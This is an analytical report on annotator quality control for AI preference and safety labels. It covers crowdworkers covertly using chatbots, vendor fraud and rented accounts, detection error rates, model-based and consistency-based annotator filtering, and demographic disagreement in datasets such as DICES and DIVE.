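The early evidence comes from a summarizing task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to shorten the abstracts of research papers, then used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate how many had used a model. A few weeks later, they and several others ran a similar task with 168 people on Prolific, described in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023).

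Two later studies concern surveys. In 2025 another team led by a Zhang, unconnected with Meta's dataset, asked Prolific participants whether they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin wrote a five-minute survey about drones and privacy and gave it to people on both platforms in July and August 2025. They recorded copying, typing and switching between browser tabs.

| Study | Platform | Estimated share using AI | Evidence |
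|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% | Classifier and keystrokes |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Prolific | 33–35% | Classifier |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Prolific | 34% | Participants' own reports |
| Xu and Malkin, 2026 | Prolific | Under 10% | Copying and other behavior |
| Xu and Malkin, 2026 | Mechanical Turk | Over 80% | Copying and other behavior |

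These figures measure different things. The 34% is based on what participants said about their habits, which nobody checked against what they did. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm which answers a model had written. Each version of their survey had only about 50 participants, but sampling error can't explain a gap between under 10% and over 80%. All their participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so a good record on Mechanical Turk, which Anthropic relied on in 2022, no longer offers much protection.

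Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 people, most of whom work on language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the researchers who had paid for written answers, 44% reported AI-written ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers either collect less data or miss some of the AI use in it. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

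None of these studies measured preference or harmlessness labels. Clicking an answer takes less effort than writing a summary, so annotators may have less reason to consult a chatbot. But a click leaves no text to examine, and long comparisons are tedious enough to tempt annotators to copy a chatbot's choice.

Copied work may even score better on a quality check. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written kept 40% of the important keywords from the original, compared with 31% for the others. The marked summaries were also much more alike. For labels, similarity is the greater danger, because ten annotators who copy from one chatbot contribute only one opinion. If 30% of a team copies from the same model, then on about 22% of items at least two out of three randomly chosen annotators will be copying, and the model's label will become the majority vote.

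### Scale AI's work for Google

In June 2025, *Inc.* magazine published an investigation of Scale AI, which had supplied annotators for OpenAI's early projects. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors, and concerned "Bulba Experts", a program to train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes the investigation in detail.

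Scale was supposed to staff the program with experts, and some of the work called for advanced degrees. Contractors instead sent in large amounts of what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Several layers of checking failed:

- A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that nobody checked backgrounds or degrees. A former contributor told *Inc.* that there was "no authentication at the beginning", as ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes.
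- The reviewers could not keep up. The former manager recalled colleagues assigning 800 spammers to one team, who then filled all of its tasks with spam.
- Some people whom Scale caught and removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Many spammers still got paid.

The volume of spam alone could overwhelm tiered review. If 800 people each submitted ten answers a day and each answer took five minutes to review, checking them all would require about 83 reviewers working eight-hour days. Spammers can produce an answer with a chatbot in seconds, so a vendor has to keep most of them out before the review stage.

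Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told supervisors to check work with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing, and to turn away or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Blocking a country excludes its honest annotators, and cheats can get around the block by using an account registered elsewhere.

A Scale spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." Scale could have had such safeguards even if the contractors' accounts are accurate, because those accounts mostly describe what was submitted to Scale and who got paid. Landymore speculates that some spam ended up in Google's models, but offers no evidence of how much. Google could have audited a sample of the work Scale delivered to estimate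 how much of it was spam, and that figure would help settle the question. ArnoldIT puts much of the blame on Google's managers for relying on Scale and not overseeing the work closely. In the BeaverTails project, by contrast, the Peking researchers checked samples themselves and rejected every batch for two weeks.

### How vendors check applicants now

Vendors now put more weight on applicants' identities. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, asks for a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax information, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. The company says every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors for suspicious behavior while people work.

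An identity check confirms who owns an account, but not who uses it. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as account owners and buyers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, where people offered to rent or sell "verified" accounts. Typically, an account owner in Europe or North America splits the earnings with a worker in a country where Outlier pays less. One Kenyan worker said that a Canadian owner gave him half. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that Scale's internal documents show the company had struggled with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

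It is hard to tell how many accounts change hands. Much of AlgorithmWatch's evidence is sellers' boasts, and one seller took the reporters' money without delivering an account. The person using a borrowed account may be careful and well qualified, but the screening results, nationality and age on record belong to someone else. This would be particularly damaging to a project like Community Alignment, which compared people's preferences by country.

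Vendors can also screen applicants by their credentials. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found that Appen, Data Annotation and Scale all named journalists as preferred candidates. Osborne said journalists made good contributors because they read and write well. A vendor can verify a degree or published articles, and an applicant can't produce either with a chatbot. But a well-qualified annotator may be just as tempted as any other to use a chatbot when the work is dull.

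A credential may also have little to do with the eventual job. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, accepted work as a "writing analyst" in 2024 and found out a week later that she would be rating and moderating AI output. *The Guardian* reported her story in an article excerpted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

Some vendors, including Mercor, also have an AI system interview applicants. A live conversation gives applicants less time to consult a chatbot than a written test does, though they could still read answers from a second screen. The interview also tests how well applicants talk, which is a different skill from patiently comparing two long answers.

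Vendors recruit on a large scale, which makes automated interviews appealing to them. The journalists Arends and Cleary describe hundreds and sometimes thousands of LinkedIn advertisements in South Africa for "AI Tutors" and "AI Trainers" at one platform, Mindrift. Forbes reports that Scale AI has moved investment away from data labeling since Meta bought a large stake in the company. Developers may therefore depend increasingly on vendors with shorter public records.

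### Bans, blocks and copy flags

The best experiment on preventing AI use is still Veselovsky and colleagues' second test on Prolific, from July 2023. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine groups, which differed in what the instructions said about AI and how hard it was to copy the text. The table shows the estimated share who used a model.

| Instructions | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
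|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use one's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. With about 80 people in each group, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The image trick is also less effective now that chatbots can read images.

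The direct request not to use ChatGPT seems to have reduced admitted use more than actual use. Among people who faced no obstacles, the share who admitted using it was 15.8% without the request and 3.0% with it, but the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 people identified by the most reliable signs admitted using it. A team that bans AI and then asks annotators whether they complied will probably overestimate the effect of the ban.

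Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it. But use was already low on Prolific. Even if four of the 50 people in the ordinary version had used a model, a drop to zero could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copying and pasting led to worse data. Perhaps people who would have pasted a good answer typed a careless one instead.

Blocking copying also removes one of the best signs of AI use. In Veselovsky and colleagues' first Prolific study, the classifier marked 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, compared with 9% when they hadn't. A team may learn more by allowing copying and recording it. But an annotator may copy a claim to search for it, or leave the page to test a link, and Anthropic wished its annotators had done this kind of checking. Before treating copying as suspicious, researchers should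 find out how often annotators they know to be careful copy text.

AI agents that operate a browser need different countermeasures. Xu and Malkin tried agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The agents' behavior varied, but they often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend including questions and instructions aimed at AI. A direct question won't catch an agent that somebody has set up to pass as a person. They also recommend attention checks that call for a written answer, because suspected AI users had answered such checks in distinctive ways. None of their participants used an agent in the summer of 2025, before these tools were widely available.

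The researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed also suggested short, interesting tasks and fair pay, which reduce the temptation to use AI. One preferred a small in-house team, with random checks of its work. Such a team suits a safety project whose hardest labels number in the thousands, but it becomes expensive when there are hundreds of thousands.

### False accusations and unexplained removals

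Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 64% mentioned a writing style typical of AI as a sign, and the same share mentioned unusually fast work. Only five had used automated detectors, which are unreliable, particularly on short texts. Style is also weak evidence. Xu and Malkin cite earlier work in which people were barely better than chance at recognizing AI text, and another study suggesting that people have begun to use words common in chatbot output.

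The risk of accusing the wrong person depends heavily on what share of annotators cheat. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI users and wrongly flags 9% of honest annotators.

| AI users per 100 annotators | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 21% |
| 80 | 64 | 2 | 3% |

Where AI use is rare, as it apparently was on Prolific in 2025, half the people this detector flags would not have used it. Repeated checks add to the risk. If each piece written without AI has a 5% chance of being flagged, someone who submits 20 such pieces has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, the errors probably cluster on people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

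Some annotators also use AI for good reasons. Meta required explanations in English for Community Alignment and removed people who seemed to be generating them with AI. An Italian annotator might have chosen an answer herself and used a chatbot only to put her reasons into English, but her text could look the same as that of someone who let the chatbot choose. In the researchers' survey, about half of those who gave a view could think of cases where AI help was partly acceptable, most often for polishing language. Telling annotators which uses are allowed and asking them to disclose those uses would prevent some mistaken removals.

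The consequences for workers can be severe. Of the 44 researchers, 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers and 16% had withheld payment. Xu and Malkin paid every participant, suspected or not. Researchers can drop doubtful data on fairly weak evidence, but should need much stronger evidence to take away someone's pay or job.

Workers often don't know what evidence a vendor has. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) reports complaints of opaque dismissals. One man who told AlgorithmWatch that he ran a team on Outlier accounts said the company had blocked 40 of them and that he couldn't work out what it was detecting. The secrecy worked as intended in his case, but it would also keep an honest annotator who was blocked by mistake from finding out why.

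For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The report lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their jobs. Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those whose tasks had an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the work accurately. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, but the complaints matter for quality control. Annotators with too little training will disagree with others, and those with too little time may use a chatbot or finish so fast that they appear to be cheating. In each case, the vendor could fault the annotator for a problem that its own training or time limits helped cause.

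Vendors have some reason to keep detection methods secret, but they can still tell annotators what they are suspected of and let them respond. For example, a vendor could ask a suspected annotator to label 20 new items on a video call and explain a few of the choices. This takes perhaps an hour and tests whether the person can do the work unaided.

### AlpacaFarm's check against GPT-4

Researchers also use models to check annotators. *AlpacaFarm* compared each annotator's choices with GPT-4's during the main work. It dropped one annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, and deleted that person's labels. Yet this annotator had passed the screening test, as one of 16 people hired from 34 candidates for agreeing with the researchers on more than 70% of the 25 questions.

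The annotator probably didn't pass the screening test by guessing. A person who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 18 of 25 questions right. Even if half of the 34 candidates had guessed, there would have been only a 31% chance that any of them passed. The annotator may well have taken the test carefully and then stopped trying. Comparing annotators' answers with a model's throughout the project can catch this drop in effort, which happens too late for a test before hiring to detect.

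The comparison also covered far more items than the test. If the 16 annotators shared the project's 10,000 comparisons equally, each labeled about 625, enough to measure each person's agreement with GPT-4 to within about four percentage points. This required no extra labels from the researchers. Random clicking would also produce 50% agreement on a choice between two answers, so the researchers had good grounds for suspicion.

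They had less reason to treat GPT-4 as correct. With a simple prompt, it agreed with the majority vote of three annotators 65% of the time, while another annotator did so 66% of the time, so GPT-4 was about as good as one more annotator. It also shared some of the annotators' biases. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the project's pool of simulated annotators, which used GPT-4 and two other models, did so 64% of the time. Checking annotators against these models would not reveal that the whole team was favoring longer answers.

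### How newer models compare with people

Models have improved a great deal since 2023. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labeled the same texts without discussing them. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha and omits the oldest model, which did worse.

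| | Students with each other | Models with students |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The researchers also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the students less than the models did. Each worker labeled only 20 texts, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them.

The students had no training and did not settle their disagreements, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. The researchers also wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, which could have favored the models. But they got similar results for three studies when they used their original, more detailed instructions. None of the 14 tasks involved judging whether a chatbot's answer was harmful.

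The same texts were difficult for both people and models. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched one student on about 89% of texts when the other two students agreed, but on only 66% when those two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that the students disagreed on.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. As with BeaverTails, vague instructions had caused much of what looked like bad labeling.

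Nakamura and colleagues recommend using several models to decide what people should review. Researchers first label a small random sample themselves, then look at texts where the models disagree, since these are most likely to expose gaps in the instructions. A safety team could do the same with harmlessness labels before hiring annotators. It should still check some items where all the models agree, because they can all make the same mistake.

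### Coverage, and what it costs

A model can check every label, whereas one person would need months to check even a tenth of the safety labels in BeaverTails. In 2023, AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, one twenty-fifth of the cost of human annotators. At that price, checking all 334,000 BeaverTails labels would have cost about $4,000, though judging harm is a different task from comparing responses, and prices have changed since.

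When a model checks every label, researchers can see within days that an annotator's agreement with it has dropped, or that the whole team disagrees with it about one kind of request. They can then spend their time reading those cases.

Checks that measure an annotator's agreement with a model should account for how clear the annotator's items were. At the rates from the political texts, an annotator with 80% clear items would agree with a model about 84% of the time, while an equally good annotator with 20% clear items would agree about 71% of the time. Only the first would meet PKU-SafeRLHF's threshold of 80% agreement with GPT-4, so a team that gives its best annotators the hardest items could end up removing them.

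### Removing people for disagreeing with a model

A rule that removes the annotators who disagree most with a model will protect those who copy from it. Suppose an honest annotator agrees with the checking model 65% of the time, and one who copies the model's answers agrees 95% of the time. The cheat gets the best score on the team, and each round of removals increases the share of cheats. Unusually high agreement on difficult items should therefore also prompt a closer look. It isn't proof of cheating, and someone who copies from a different model may not stand out.

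A careful annotator can also have low agreement with the model. For example, an annotator who dislikes padding might agree with the model 80% of the time on the half of the items where length doesn't matter, but only 20% of the time on the other half, where the model picks a padded answer. Her overall agreement would be 50%, the same as for someone who clicks at random and for the annotator whom AlpacaFarm removed.

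Researchers can tell these two people apart by repeating some items a few weeks later. The annotator who dislikes padding will mostly make the same choices, while the one who clicks at random will repeat only about half of them. Reading a few of the disagreements would also help, especially if the researcher doesn't know which answer the model preferred.

On some safety topics, models are consistently wrong by the standards of the people concerned. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, 321 people judged the level of distress in Reddit posts from six communities, including veterans, mothers and fathers. When members of a community saw little or no distress in a post, the study's nine open-weight model configurations agreed with them only 31–44% of the time, mostly because they overestimated it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in these posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more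 cautious.

A veteran who judged every such post as other veterans did would therefore agree with one of those open-weight models on fewer than half of the posts. Outsiders who didn't know where the posts came from overestimated and underestimated distress about equally often, so the models' errors followed a different pattern. Telling a model about the community reduced its overestimates but sometimes made it underestimate distress. A team that removed annotators for disagreeing with such a model would lose the people who understood the posts best.

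## What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Removing annotators for disagreeing with a model, a majority or the researchers requires deciding whose ratings are correct. Checking each annotator's ratings against their own earlier ones avoids that decision. If a person rates the same response harmful on Monday and harmless on Friday, at least one rating is a poor measure of what they think, whichever rating is correct.

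In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether a label records a preference at all before asking how to combine labels. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model on preference labels.) They also tested how dropping the less consistent half of the annotators affected a set of harm ratings.

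### From no opinion to a settled preference

The idea comes from opinion polling. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum from no opinion to a genuine preference. They illustrate this with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same message, and sorted these cases into four types.

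| Type | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real opinion | A standard reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
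| Measurement artifact: the task fails to capture the person's view | An answer that only repeated the user's message rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | An answer agreeing with a political statement rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The researchers could not see what the annotators were thinking, so they sorted the cases mainly by content. They called a case a non-attitude when they could imagine no reason for a stable preference, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were put in that category. They matched the message, the answer and the model but not the rest of the conversation, so some people may have been reacting to earlier messages. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent.

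### Testing an annotator against themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to test an annotator's consistency. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, show the same two answers in the opposite order, or check whether the annotator's ratings of related items fit together.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested rewording on a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people from Prolific rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

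The reactor prompts may not have been equivalent, though. Their average ratings were 80 and 65, so many people apparently saw the same difference between them. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, which could reasonably sound worse. Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app give stronger evidence of unstable judgments. Their averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Some of these people rated the first prompt higher and others the second, as one would expect if their judgments were unstable.

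For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15–20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat. If researchers repeat 20 yes-or-no items and require at least 14 matching answers, they keep about 6% of annotators who click at random and remove about 9% of those who would give the same answer 80% of the time.

The repeated items should include some easy ones. An annotator who leans toward one of two answers and picks it 75% of the time will make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such inconsistency can reflect a real but weak preference, and that training on that preference can be defensible.

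### What the filter changed

For the filtering experiment, the researchers needed a score for everyone in PluriHarms. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. They then measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

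The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything in the theme about the same. A ratio near 1 means their ratings varied as much within the theme as across the random sets, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. To imitate a typical labeling project, they repeatedly drew five people at random and took a majority vote, counting a prompt as harmful if its rating was above 50. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points.

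The paper's appendix supports smaller effects. The more consistent half of the team reached a different verdict from the whole team on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and the less consistent half did so on 11. The reported 18.6% matches the sum of these counts, 28 out of 150. No prompt should appear in both counts, because the whole team's vote is an average of the two halves' votes and should agree with at least one of them. The 18.6% is therefore best read as the share of prompts on which the two halves gave opposite verdicts. The 13.2-point figure is also the gap between the halves. If they were equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the mean by about 6.6 points.

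Dropping half of the team at random would also change some verdicts, because Li and colleagues chose many prompts that people were likely to disagree about. If the share of people calling a prompt harmful were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a random half of the 100 people would reach a different verdict from the whole team on about six of the 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare their filter with random halves, but it changed 17 verdicts, well above six, and the gap in mean ratings is far too large to be chance.

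Filtering out annotators can therefore change a dataset's final labels substantially, even if no one relabels an item or rewrites an instruction. It can also shift the labels in one direction. The removed annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, so a model trained on the remaining labels would probably learn to be stricter.

### Why the filtered labels may not be better

The inconsistency ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful person should often give different ratings within a theme. For example, the average rating was 28 for a question about how a school records and shares grades, and 51 for one about the personal details it keeps on students.

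Two hypothetical annotators each rate five prompts about self-harm, five about privacy and five about money, with each set running from mild to severe. The first gives every self-harm prompt 90, every privacy prompt 50 and every money prompt 10. The second rates the prompts in each set 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how much damage an answer could do. Their ratios are 0 and about 1.2, so the filter would keep the first annotator, who reacts only to the subject, and remove the second, who reads each request closely.

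This could also help explain why people with low ratios gave higher harm ratings. A person who treats any mention of self-harm as dangerous will give ratings that are both high and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the strong negative correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings (−0.65) as a sign that unstable judgments are more permissive, but some permissive people may have been making finer distinctions.

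The experiment also had no independent standard of harm, so the flipped verdicts show that the two halves disagreed but not which half was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. OpenAI's summarization team had found that dropping its less reliable annotators did not improve its reward model.

A cutoff at the median also removes half of any team, however good its annotators are. The ratios in PluriHarms varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and everyone in the data had already passed attention checks. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted a person's ratio, so a team could look as diverse after filtering as before despite losing many of its more permissive members.

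### Disagreeing with oneself and disagreeing with others

An annotator can be self-consistent and still disagree with colleagues. One who misreads the instructions and applies the wrong rule every time will pass any test based on repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Researchers would have to ask both annotators how they understood the word.

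An annotator can repeat their own answers reliably and still disagree with most of the team. Before removing anyone, researchers should find out whether the disagreement comes from a misread rule or a settled minority view.

Comparing how often annotators repeat their own labels with how often they agree with each other helps show why a team disagrees. If there are two possible labels and all annotators favor the same one on each item but choose it only 80% of the time, they will repeat themselves 68% of the time and agree with each other 68% of the time. If they repeat themselves 90% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time, most of the disagreement is between people with stable but different views, and concentrating harder would not remove it.

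### Removing people until the rest agree

In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) decided which annotators to drop based on their agreement with others. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk how long a tweet's author would stay in the city they had posted it from. About 2,500 people took part, and five labeled each tweet. The researchers threw out about 30% of the labels because workers had failed checks or clicked at random.

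They wanted a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.6. For each batch, they estimated every worker's competence with a statistical model called MACE, which infers reliability from patterns of agreement among workers' labels. They deleted all labels from the worker with the lowest score, recalculated alpha, and repeated this until it reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68. After all the filtering, each tweet had an average of 2.5 labels left.

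The researchers kept deleting labels until alpha was high enough, so an alpha of 0.68 mostly shows that the procedure worked as designed. The same alpha would be good evidence of quality if it came from a team with no annotators removed.

The same procedure can raise alpha even when every annotator is careful. Suppose ten people label 100 answers. They all agree on 50, labeling half of those harmful and half harmless. On each of the other 50, the same six people say "harmful" and the other four say "harmless". A score based on agreement would normally rank the four lowest.

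| Annotators left | Say "harmful" on disputed answers | Say "harmless" on disputed answers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |

The procedure stops after removing three annotators, with alpha well above 0.6. The removals haven't made any label more accurate, but they have raised support for "harmful" on the disputed answers from 60% to 86%. Anyone who sees only the final data will think the annotators were close to agreement.

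Yu and colleagues had a better check because they also had language models label the tweets. The workers' combined labels matched the models' on only 36% of tweets, less than expected by chance given how often each group used each label. The models' labels may have been the wrong ones, and alpha could not have settled that either. The researchers then examined why the labels differed. Some labels assumed a two-week quarantine, and others gave the length of a visit to a building instead of a stay in the city. The researchers rejected labels with clear mistakes like these and discarded tweets that were too ambiguous. Unlike in the earlier removals, they had a reason for each decision.

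Their question has a factual answer, since the author stayed for some length of time. A worker who disagrees with everyone else about it is therefore more likely to be wrong than one who disagrees about whether a joke is harmful.

### How DIVE reviewed suspicious raters

*Whose View of Safety?* describes DIVE, a dataset of image ratings that shows how researchers can look for careless annotators without treating disagreement as proof of carelessness. DIVE's researchers recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images and the prompts behind them. The attention checks were harmless images, such as a photo of an Irish dog.

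The researchers first marked 20 raters as low quality for submitting too few ratings or skipping attention checks. They then flagged others who took less than 20 minutes in total, wrote fewer than two comments, gave more than 35 "not harmful" ratings, answered inconsistently or made mistakes on the attention checks.

Reviewers checked the flagged work by hand and considered whether a mistake was reasonable, for instance because the rater had chosen "Unsure" or explained the rating. They also looked for mechanical patterns, nonsensical reasons for harm, and very short times on individual images. They could decide to keep a rater's data because of thoughtful comments.

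Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists 70 low-quality raters out of 707, so about 50 were presumably marked after the first step. The published dataset still includes their 3,246 ratings, labeled as filtered out, so other researchers can check whether the removals changed the results.

Manual review mattered most for raters who often chose "not harmful". When rating harm to themselves from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.77 and Black raters 1.20, while men averaged 0.85 and women 1.08. Automatic removal would probably have disproportionately excluded White men, including those who had looked carefully and seen little harm.

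The reviewers still had to use judgment, and the method favors raters who like to explain themselves. A careful rater who works fast and writes no explanations could have their data removed.

Agreement among DIVE's raters was low, with a reliability of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance. Some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. Among Black raters aged 18 to 27, reliability was 0.33 within the group and 0.24 between them and everyone else. Carelessness scattered among the raters would not make members of one group agree more with each other than with outsiders.

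### Safety ratings by group in DICES

The DICES dataset contains chatbot conversations in which people tried to provoke an unsafe reply. In one part of it, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of the raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

*DICES Dataset* reports that the experts' gold rating differed from the majority vote on 34% of these conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A person who always voted with the majority would have matched the experts on only 66% of conversations and failed a 75% cutoff like OpenAI's. Using the expert labels as gold questions would have removed many of the members of the public whose views the dataset was meant to record.

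*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed these ratings together with ratings that people in the United States and India gave to 990 more conversations. The study treated an unusually high rate of disagreement as one reason to inspect a rater's answers, and removed 31 raters only after a manual check.

Researchers found that a rater's age, gender and ethnicity affected safety ratings in combination. The effect of gender varied by ethnic group, for instance, and was particularly strong among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded especially strongly to how severe the harm was, though only ten raters were Indigenous.

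Group membership is still a poor predictor of how one person will rate harm. In PluriHarms, people's demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. Replacing a removed annotator with someone of the same age and ethnicity therefore may not restore the missing view.

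### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a dissenting annotator should stay depends on why the developer asked for their judgment. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's own judgment, as in OpenAI's summarization project. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, about either the facts or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they have some right to decide how the model should behave, much like a small legislature.

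A developer should consider a witness's evidence because it may be right, but it should follow a legislature's decision because the legislature has the authority to make it, even if the developer would have decided otherwise. Coyne doesn't think an individual annotator has such authority. A group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by their decisions.

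Each role supports a different selection rule. The last column applies Coyne's argument to removals.

| Role | Whom to choose | Does disagreement justify removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Yes, if they keep departing from the developer's labels |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Only if it shows that they lack that knowledge |
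| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community | No |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | No |

Coyne places Anthropic's choice of good writers mainly in the evidence role, unlike OpenAI's InstructGPT test. He thinks some roles can be combined. A jury, for example, has authority partly because it is likely to find the truth. But he considers extension and authority incompatible, because a developer that selects people for agreeing with it removes the independence their authority depends on.

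Removing annotators who don't read the items is compatible with all of the roles, since they have not made a judgment. Removing annotators who contradict themselves is harder to justify under the authority role, because voters who are unsure or change their minds don't usually lose their vote.

### Testing the roles on a disputed reply

One DICES conversation shows how much the choice of role matters. The user writes, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

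If the annotators' job is to apply the developer's judgment, the developer's policy determines which labels are correct. If that policy treats a cheerful reply to a mention of lynching as unsafe, the 35 people who said "safe" were wrong, and the developer should explain the rule to them. It can replace those who keep making the same mistake.

If the annotators provide evidence about whether the reply could do harm, the developer should look for people who know what lynching has meant to Black Americans and how such a reply would come across. Their reasons matter more than a vote, because a team in which nobody recognized the reference could all agree and still miss the harm.

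If annotators' ratings provide evidence about public opinion, the developer should report the split, not just the majority, and needs a representative sample. DICES is not representative, because its researchers aimed for similar numbers from each ethnic group. In a population that was 60% White, 12% Black and 28% from other groups, the DICES rates would put the share who say "unsafe" at about 48%, no longer a majority. With only 25 White and 23 Black raters, the true figure could easily be above or below half.

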